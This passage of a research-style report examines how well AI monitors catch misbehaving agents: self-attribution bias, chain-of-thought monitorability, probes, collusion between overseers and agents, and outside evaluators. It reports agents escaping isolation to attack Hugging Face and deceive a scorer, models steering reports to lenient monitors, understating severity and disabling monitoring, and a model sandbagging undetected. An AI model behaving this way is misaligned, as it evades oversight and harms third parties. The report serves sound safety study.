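| Related monitor with shared blind spots | 60% | 60 |
| Two identical copies of the related monitor | 60% | 60 |
| Weaker monitor from another family | 40% | 40 |
| Related monitor plus an unrelated one that misses 20% | 12% | 12 |

The weaker monitor does better than the related one here, even though it would score lower on a general test of ability. Adding an unrelated monitor helps most, but only if its misses are independent of the first monitor's. If it misses half of the 60 errors that the first monitor missed, 30 get through instead of 12.

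Adding a second monitor also increases the number of false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound results, and they do so independently, people have to review about 88 false alarms instead of 45.

### Disguising the author or changing the judge

A developer can try to hide who wrote an answer by rewording it, but this can only remove the part of self-preference that depends on authorship, which may be small. Mahbub and Feng used a reading-comprehension experiment to study whether synonyms and paraphrases reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment and checked whether judges favoured their own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers. Two of the three judges did not, and the third did by 6.5 percentage points.

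Replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms makes the judge somewhat less likely to choose that answer when it is wrong. But if the judge first paraphrases the competing answer so that both are in its own style, it can favour its own wrong answers more than before, apparently because only the content still distinguishes them and it picks the answer it agrees with. Rewording also risks damaging the evidence a monitor needs. For instance, a paraphrase of a computer program may leave out the faulty line.

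The evidence is mixed on whether having the judge reason before it gives a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, and that long reasoning reduced it most. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after accounting for question difficulty, and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on their simple instructions.

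Using a judge from a different family avoids family preference, but that judge may have weaknesses of its own. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model audit the verdicts of a judge that could be swayed by misleading cues, such as a user's stated preference for one answer. An auditor from the judge's own family recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and which outside auditor worked best depended on the kind of cue. Qwen2.5-72B and OpenAI's GPT-4o both handled appeals to authority or majority opinion better than a user's preference, so a developer could pair models from two companies and still have two overseers with the same weakness.

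Pombal and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference, though some bias remained, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families, so adding a poor judge for diversity may not be worthwhile. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families on a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

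*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking a judge against known answers separately for each model it grades. In the example above, a developer with 50 known errors by this agent could easily tell a monitor that misses 60% of them from one that misses 20%. Such checks are feasible for mathematics or for programs with reliable tests, but much harder for work that people can't check, where developers most need a monitor and have the fewest known errors to test it on.

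## Does an AI monitor judge better when it shares the agent's conversation or reads its reasoning?

A coding assistant can change a program and then, in the same conversation, judge whether the change is safe. This is convenient because the model has just read all the relevant files. The developer could instead paste the change into a new conversation and ask the same model, or another one, to review it. The developer could also show the reviewer only what the agent did, or include its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts.

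Judging from inside the agent's conversation has mostly made monitors more lenient, while reading the agent's reasoning from outside has mostly helped them detect misconduct, although both can give them more context.

### Reviewing work in the conversation that produced it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins, Wang and Roger had ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate actions in three formats. In the fresh-context format, a user's message presented the action with no sign that the model had produced it. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model acted and rated its action in a single reply.

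One task was to write patches, small changes meant to fix problems in real software, and rate how correct they were. The researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random good patch a better score than a random bad one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. The results below are for GPT-5 rating its own patches.

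| Where GPT-5 rated the patch | AUROC | Wrongly ranked pairs per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

Sharing a conversation raised the monitor's ratings of bad patches more than its ratings of good ones, so the monitor became worse at telling them apart. If every rating had risen equally, the ranking would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the leniency by requiring a higher score.

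In a separate security test, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches in which it complied. A good reviewer should reject all of these. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work.

In a simulated company where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

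A developer gains much more from moving the work to a new conversation than from removing the author's name, since stating who wrote a patch typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason longer before it rated the code didn't reliably reduce the bias either. The bias sometimes weakened when the reasoning was long, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the model's own work.

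Nobody knows exactly what causes the bias. Khullar and colleagues compare it to people's tendency to stand by a decision because they made it, and suggest that training models to behave consistently may contribute.

The monitors inside the conversation had no extra information about the action, so the experiment could measure the harm from sharing a conversation but not any benefit. In a long job, the conversation would contain things a reviewer needs, such as what the user asked for an hour earlier. But a developer can give the reviewer that information without making it the author by copying the whole transcript into a new conversation. The main drawback is the extra computing needed to read the transcript again. Moving a bank examiner to another bank has a much larger drawback, because her knowledge can't be copied to her successor.

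The tasks were short and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the bias in today's agents, which can work for hours, is unknown.

### Why tests on other models' work miss the problem

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of good and bad actions by people or other models. This takes few resources and lets them compare many monitors on the same cases. However, the bias is usually strongest when the monitor actually produced the action, so these tests can miss it.

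When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, even though those formats presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who ran only this test would think the formats were harmless. The result also counts against the idea that the formats only make the rating request gentler, since that should have raised the ratings of GPT-5's patches too.

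Suppose a monitor gives other models' bad patches an average of 3 out of 10 and their good patches an average of 8, so the developer blocks anything below 5. When the monitor reviews its own patches in the same conversation where it wrote them, the bad ones average 5.5 and most of them get through. The developer didn't catch this in testing because the test didn't include the monitor's own patches.

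Testing with a fixed collection of essays can even suggest the opposite bias. When the models rated essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten rated them as more harmful on average if the conversation presented the essays as the model's own.

Still, tests on fixed collections sometimes reveal leniency. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. A developer should take a bad result on such a test seriously, but a good result is weak evidence that the monitor will judge its own actions fairly.

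A better test would have the model do its own work and then compare its ratings of that work with the truth. This is hard for serious misconduct, because a model may rarely commit any while researchers are watching.

### What a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

Suppose an agent deletes a file while repairing a program. The file may have been out of date, or it may have contained a test that the repair would fail. A monitor that sees only the deletion has to guess why the agent did it, but the agent's reasoning may explain it.

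OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares monitors that can read only the agent's actions and final answer, only its reasoning, or everything. It uses 13 kinds of test in 24 environments. In one, the agent gets a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly, so any solution that passes must involve cheating. In another, the agent solves a mathematics problem that has only a few known ways to solve it, and the monitor looks for evidence that the agent used one of them.

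For most tests, the researchers scored a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flagged by the share of innocent cases it left alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that correctly judges 90% of each kind scores 0.81.

Tests with hints need an extra step. The researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer D, and the monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the agent. For any single answer, nobody can be sure, because the agent might have chosen D anyway. The researchers therefore compare its answers with and without the hint. In one of their examples, the agent chooses D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then explain at least this share of the D answers:

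(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

A monitor gets full credit for detection if it flags at least 71% of the D answers, which is a generous standard. If the agent follows the hint to D 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint explains 80 of every 85 D answers. A monitor could flag only 60 of those 80 and still get full credit, despite missing a quarter of them.

Monitors that saw only the agent's actions and answers generally did poorly. Those that read only its reasoning did much better, and those that could read everything usually did best. Thinking for longer also improved a monitor's performance more when it could read the reasoning.

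The main monitor in these comparisons was GPT-5 Thinking, which was also one of the agents. When it monitored itself, it shared the agent's training but read the agent's work from outside the conversation. Reading the reasoning also helped it monitor other companies' models, so the benefit doesn't depend on the monitor and agent being the same model.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in open models given misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, and more than 90% for two of the models. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so reading the reasoning as well wouldn't have helped.

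Reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor most when the agent needs to think in order to misbehave. An agent whose tools failed can falsely write that the task is done without thinking it through first. Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors missed some of these lies even when they could read the agent's reasoning. The monitors also had trouble detecting when a model's moral judgement of an anecdote depended on what the user seemed to want.

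More reasoning usually makes an agent easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length and performs about as well. The researchers call the extra computing or small loss of ability from this swap a "monitorability tax".

Extra context can also mislead a monitor, because an agent's account of its reasons may make a bad action seem acceptable.

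### Asking the agent about its own conduct

An agent's conversation can help an outside monitor even if the agent judges its own work poorly. OpenAI asked agents questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after they finished, while they still had access to their earlier reasoning. A separate monitor then read the new reasoning as well as the original work.

These follow-up questions improved monitoring, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly the first time, and asking repeatedly helped further. But the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's reply. The agents often revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. This suggests questioning the agent but leaving the judgment to a monitor outside the conversation. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

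OpenAI has also trained models to confess. After answering, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. This addresses the problem of an overseer who has the relevant information but gains by withholding it.

A model's confession comes from the same conversation as the conduct it describes, and sharing a conversation in this way made monitors lenient in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Training for honesty might overcome this leniency, but the study didn't test that. Until someone tests it, a developer can treat an admission as a good reason to investigate without taking a clean report as proof that nothing went wrong.

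### A model whose reasoning reveals less

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, described access to models' reasoning as a fragile opportunity and warned that training or new model designs could make the reasoning less informative. That December, OpenAI reported that two of its largest training runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability, but cautioned that larger runs might.

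OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors failed to catch it deliberately doing badly on tests, and they sometimes missed sabotage.

OpenAI says its concern rests largely on these adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, the technical report accompanying the model, where OpenAI reports that monitorability also fell on its standard tests. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most lengths of output. The decline therefore doesn't seem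 limited to cases where OpenAI hid part of the evidence from the monitor.

It also makes one of OpenAI's reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the flags depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning, the lower count could mean that Astra misbehaved less often or that its monitors missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but the flag count alone isn't enough to confirm it.

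Astra also has more control than Sol over its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by telling a model how to write its chain of thought, for example in lowercase letters only, and checking whether it complies. The news site Forkast reports that the success rate rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. This ability doesn't mean a model will hide misconduct, but it makes the reasoning less dependable as evidence if the model ever has a reason to hide it.

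Astra's design may be part of the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so more of the work can happen without appearing in words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

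Written reasoning can remain useful to a monitor when a model loops. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model much smaller than Astra as its number of loops increased. In several examples, its final answers became shorter and stopped mentioning the cue that had influenced them, while its reasoning still mentioned it. On some tasks, monitors that saw only answers lost more accuracy than those that read the reasoning. The small model may be a poor guide to Astra, but the result suggests that looping can make actions less informative too.

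When a model's reasoning has become less useful to monitors, developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) substantially restored the reasoning's usefulness in such models through further training. The same method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models without this problem on three safety benchmarks.

If developers train a model on what its monitor finds, they can make its reasoning less reliable as evidence. In simple trials, Guan, Wang and colleagues rewarded models according to what their reasoning contained, and found in tests that the models became harder to monitor. OpenAI prefers to treat the chain of thought as a private workspace and not to penalise the model in training for what it writes there. Shareholders face a similar problem if a chief executive stops confiding in a board that uses what he says against him.

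### Self-monitors, outside monitors and probes

If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on agents' actions or internal states. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared these sources of evidence using three large open models as agents: Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a harmful side task the user hadn't requested.

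Outside monitors, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, read the agent's actions and scored each step from 0 to 100 for suspicion. A self-monitor, another copy of the agent, scored the same transcript in a fresh context, so it shared the agent's training but not its conversation. Neither kind of monitor could read the agent's reasoning.

The researchers also used probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. They trained the probes on 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. After each of the agent's steps, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had worked on a hidden side task. The probes compared the agent's internal state after the answer "Yes" with its state after "No". They had much closer access to the agent than the other monitors, but they didn't rely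 on the agent's own verdict.

The table shows results from BashArena, a set of computer administration tasks. Each percentage is the share of steps from the start of the side task onwards that the overseer flagged when it could wrongly flag at most 1% of innocent steps. The AUROC is in brackets.

| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Self-monitor | Best probe design on these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) | 73% (0.980) |
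| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% (0.967) | No usable cut-off (0.866) | 66% (0.972) |
| Kimi K3 | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) | 92% (0.991) |

Self-monitors were not consistently better or worse than Haiku. Kimi K3 monitored itself well, but perhaps because it is a good monitor in general. In SHADE-Arena, another set of tasks, Qwen flagged 30% of its own suspect steps at the same false alarm rate, while Kimi K3 flagged between 45% and 48% of them. The monitor's ability may therefore matter more than whether it shares the agent's training. To separate these two effects properly, researchers would need to have every model monitor every agent.

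Nemotron's percentage is missing because it gave the maximum score to 1.03% of innocent steps, which meant no cut-off could keep its false alarms below 1%. Its AUROC is a fairer guide to its performance, although that was also the lowest in the table.

Haiku and the probe had almost the same AUROC for Qwen, but the probe caught twice as much. AUROC covers every possible cut-off, including those that produce far too many false alarms for people to check. That comparison included 27,723 innocent steps, so even a 1% false alarm rate means about 277 false alarms. A developer choosing a monitor should therefore look at how much it catches at a false alarm rate the developer can handle.

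Outside monitors can also refuse to assess a step. In SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess about half of Qwen's suspect steps, mostly because its provider's safety filter blocked material about hacking. It refused only about 5% of innocent steps, so a refusal was a useful warning, but a developer can't learn much from a refusal that doesn't explain the problem.

Haiku also supplied the labels that determined which steps counted as part of a side task. Any mistakes it made as both labeler and monitor would make it look better as a monitor, but the probe still did better. The researchers checked some labels by having Haiku label the steps again with the agent's reasoning also visible. On disputed steps in SHADE-Arena, the new labels matched those of a stronger model about twice as often as the original labels did. Agreement did not clearly improve in BashArena. The stronger model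 had read the same reasoning, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the new labels were right.

Probes can also detect some lies that no reader of the text could identify. If two models deny having the same hidden goal in identical words, and only one of them has it, a monitor that reads the denials can only guess which is false. In one such comparison, the probe's AUROC was 0.995. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five but only 0.63 for the worst.

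A simpler measure did about as well on these eight models. It compared the probability the model gave to an honest answer with the probability it gave to a dishonest one, instead of relying on the answer the model chose. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An agent's own response can therefore contain evidence against it even when the answer is a denial.

A probe can fail if the relevant information isn't active in the conversation. One model had learned to promote a particular cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers. The model behaved normally with free users, and when it told them it had no goal of promoting the company, the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Testing a model in one role may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in another.

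The agents in the side-task tests were told to misbehave, and the researchers set each cut-off using the same data they used to measure performance. The results may be worse for an agent that misbehaves without instructions, or on unfamiliar tasks. Using a probe also requires access to the agent's internal states. For a closed model such as Astra, only the developer and people it authorizes can get that access.

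## Would AI overseers side with the agents they watch?

An overseer that doesn't report an agent's misconduct may have failed to recognise it or, more worryingly, may have recognised it and kept quiet. To collude in this way, the overseer needs a reason to protect the agent, and the two must hide what they are doing from the principal, who could otherwise replace the overseer. The overseer usually also needs some reason to expect the same protection in return, although one that just wants the agent to succeed could do without this.

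### What could replace a bribe

In Tirole's model the agent pays the supervisor to stay silent, but a language model has no use for money. A typical monitor can't collect a favour later either, because it reads one transcript, gives a verdict and remembers nothing about it. Tirole expected long relationships to make collusion easier, so two copies of a model that interact only once should find it hard to collude.

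An AI overseer might protect a copy of itself without a bribe if both want the same outcome, just as an inspector may protect an agent out of fondness. If the overseer values the copy's success as much as its own, the reward for honest reporting has to equal everything the principal recovers.

However, two copies of the same model don't necessarily have the same goal. When two copies of a chess program play each other, each tries to win. If training has taught a model to do well at whatever task it has, a copy whose task is to find faults will try to find them. The overseer is more likely to side with the agent if training has given the model a lasting aim, such as avoiding retraining, because every copy then has a reason to hide evidence that might lead to retraining.

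An AI overseer might also side with the agents it watches out of habit, without being bribed. Developers train some models to work in teams, and such a model might keep helping other agents when its developer would want it to report them.

### The case that collusion is fragile

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can have very capable AI systems check one another without collusion if the systems are diverse and have separate tasks. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from one of his earlier reports, applies the argument to systems that only answer questions. It examines what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most selfish superintelligence.

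AI overseers might not side with the agents they watch, partly because a conspiracy needs everyone to stay silent. Suppose each reviewer of a dangerous plan has an 80% chance of keeping quiet, and they all decide independently. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 64% with two reviewers, 11% with ten, and about 1% with twenty. A conspirator would also have to guess which of the others might talk, which would be harder if the others had different training, information and tasks.

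One honest report is enough only if the principal can check it. If nineteen reviewers call a plan safe and one calls it dangerous, a principal who can't tell who is right may well believe the nineteen. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when the honest reviewer can point to evidence the principal can verify, such as a faulty line of code.

Critics reply that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. Making them rivals may not prevent this. Suppose two AI systems each want sole control of a prize worth 1, and people will switch both off if either reports the other. Tossing a coin for the prize is worth 0.5 to each system, and being switched off is worth 0, so both would rather make a deal. Only systems with exactly opposite goals could never both gain from a deal. The critics add that very capable systems might predict one another's decisions well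 enough to trust each other, while people couldn't predict any of them.

Drexler needs to show only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. He also doubts that every capable system is a unified mind with lasting goals of its own. But a developer has to know that its own arrangement works. Some people who find his case convincing for large groups of systems still expect two highly capable ones to collude, and a developer that checks a model with a single copy of itself has neither a large group nor a diverse one.

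### Copies that decide alike

If the twenty reviewers are copies of one model and reason in the same way, the chance that they all keep quiet stays at 80% however many there are. To coordinate, each only has to realise that the others are probably reaching the same decision, so they don't need to communicate.

Suppose two copies have both broken a rule, and each reviews the other's work. A copy gains 2 by reporting the other and loses 5 if the other reports it. If it treats the other's choice as fixed, it should report, because it is then 2 better off whatever the other does. But suppose it thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability m. Its expected results are

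report: 2 − 5m

keep quiet: −5(1 − m)

Keeping quiet is better when m is above 0.7. Two copies with similar prompts could reach that figure, though two strangers might never do so. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

The principal can make reporting the better choice, even when m is 1, by rewarding a report with more than 5. It can also avoid giving the overseer work that a copy will review, although a copy acting as overseer might still reason that it could easily have been the agent. This analysis assumes that models care about such payoffs and reason about them in this way, which is a strong assumption for a monitor that spends a few seconds on each transcript.

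### Which monitor would an agent choose?

An agent that can choose its overseer may not need to collude with it. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 would report their own misbehaviour. They use "monitorability disposition" to mean a model's willingness to make itself monitorable and stay monitored.

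Each model could open a channel to a monitor, describe what it had done wrong, rate how serious it was, and close the channel. The 150 cases came in three groups of 50: mathematics and science problems with a planted hint, similar problems where the hint looked like leaked material, and requests for advice where the model knew something personal about the user, such as their age. GPT-5 read each complete session and judged whether the model had anything to report.

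When reporting was optional, models made about 16% as many reports as there were cases that warranted one. This rose to 87% when the model had to use one of the tools, and to 147% when its evaluation depended on using one. These percentages count unwarranted reports too, so they can exceed 100% and don't show how many real cases the models reported.

In Golchin and Wetter's study, models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high severity, but they labelled 474 of them low. When Golchin and Wetter write that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, they seem to be referring to the models' own labels. A principal would have found almost none of these problems without reading the reports labelled low.

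Most models strongly preferred an AI monitor to a human one when choosing between the two. The researchers then offered them an AI monitor and three people, described as junior, senior and lead. Among the people, the junior got the most reports, the senior far fewer and the lead almost none. The two DeepSeek models still used the AI most, but gpt-oss-120b switched mainly to the junior, as did Kimi K2.6 except in the advice cases.

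Golchin and Wetter conclude that models choose whichever monitor they expect to be most lenient. The models mostly explained that an AI monitor would be more efficient and less of a burden. The researchers reject this explanation because the tool descriptions didn't mention efficiency or burden. But the descriptions didn't mention leniency either, and a model could have learned from ordinary text that people's time is scarce. Similarly, an office worker who thinks she has made a trivial mistake tells a junior colleague before she bothers the head of department. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering a strict junior monitor and a lenient lead, and telling the models which is strict and which is lenient.

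The study also found that the two models least willing to report themselves were the most likely to turn monitoring off. In this test, the first tool a model chose failed twice before it worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro disabled monitoring in 47% of runs with two monitors, gpt-oss-120b in 20% to 24% of runs, and the other two models in at most 3%. However, four models are too few to establish a general pattern. Each model's evaluation also depended on using at least one tool, and turning monitoring off counted as using one. In the runs classed as disabling, the models made only disabling calls, so some may have been meeting this requirement in the easiest way.

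None of this shows how an AI monitor would treat an agent, because opening a channel produced only a confirmation message. But it does suggest that developers shouldn't let agents choose their monitors, since the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors and got reports that made them look clean.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

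Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, which makes them look more divided than they were. The attack began more than two days after the board did, and some agents had finished by then, so many of the other 500 probably had no chance to join. Among 533 agents on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% joined quickly. Before the attack, agents on the board mostly shared ideas for cheating the test, though some worked together on solving their tasks in the intended way.

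A few agents held back. One recognised that another's uploads were malicious and decided to stay out. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack itself, and it objected to this method without questioning the attack as a whole.

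No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it but didn't look for one. One agent found a private key in some logs and alerted the other agents on the message board.

Many of the agents stayed silent even though they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." But nobody had asked these agents to oversee one another or given them a channel for reports. The incident is therefore good evidence against relying on agents to volunteer information about their peers, and weaker evidence about a monitor whose job is to report.

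Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, which gives some idea of what could motivate an agent in place of a bribe. Some agents had several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Most therefore had their own reason to join, apart from any loyalty to the others.

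Other behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. Agents seldom traded favours explicitly, but they freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some passed their notes to others as their own runs were ending, when nobody could repay them. Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, occasionally under pressure from other agents. Many of these volunteers believed they could no longer get a valid score, so they may have felt they had little to lose. One researcher suggested that training to collaborate in other settings could explain why agents followed one another's requests.

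The agents also sometimes thought alike without being in touch. Two of them separately thought of creating a personal inbox on the board, about five hours apart. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them. This shows that copies can coordinate easily, but not that they reason about one another's choices as the two rule-breaking copies do in the example.

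The third requirement, concealment, was only partly met. Agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer they believed would read their transcripts. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding anything from people.

### Collusion or a shared point of view?

The investigators faced the same problem. They couldn't read all the transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was therefore overseeing other copies of itself and many copies of another OpenAI model.

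Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description. The first AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have made it sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved the action. But those agents were complicit, so their approval didn't make the action less serious.

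The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately made the agents look better. They worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage it to do the same. A simpler explanation is that Sol took on the outlook of whatever it had just read. Sol also made mistakes that protected nobody, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart, so unreliable analysis alone isn't a sign of collusion.

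A developer could tell the two apart by changing the overseer's incentives while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose a monitor reports 50 of 100 planted faults in a copy's work. The developer then tells it that people will recheck every verdict. If it now reports 52, it probably can't recognise most of the faults it missed. If it reports 90, it could have found about 40 more the first time. It may have hidden them or just not looked carefully, and its reasoning or internal state might show which.

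A test for collusion would be better if it varied both who wrote the work and whether the agent will later review the monitor's own work. If only the author varies, a monitor that is harsher on a different model's work than on a copy's could be colluding, but self-preference and self-attribution bias can produce the same pattern. A monitor that becomes more lenient when the agent will later review its work is responding to something unrelated to the quality of the work it is judging.

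Even this test would miss a monitor that protects other agents without expecting anything in return, as some of the agents at Hugging Face seemed willing to do. A capable monitor might also recognise the planted faults as a test and report them all.

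## What have evaluators working inside AI companies found so far?

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI companies came under pressure to let outsiders check their safety work from the inside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies host outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that his company would do so and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

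The company is the agent in these arrangements, the evaluator is the overseer, and the public is the principal. Both programmes are very new, and the main findings so far come from two studies that began before them, one at each company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR can then object in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to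 share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. In the bottom tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.

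OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

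The other two are Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's job sounds more like a consultant's than an overseer's, though it will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. The rules are stricter for what employees tell Apollo in conversation, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo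 can publish this if it can verify it in the logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, although it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where employees message one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

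These rules remove much of what an overseer gains by working on site. A resident bank examiner can learn about a problem when a trader complains in casual conversation, but an OpenAI employee who wants to complain to Apollo must already be on the list or accept that her employer will know about the conversation.

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies have given METR access and tokens, which let it use their models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering.

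The table compares four arrangements, including the two earlier studies.

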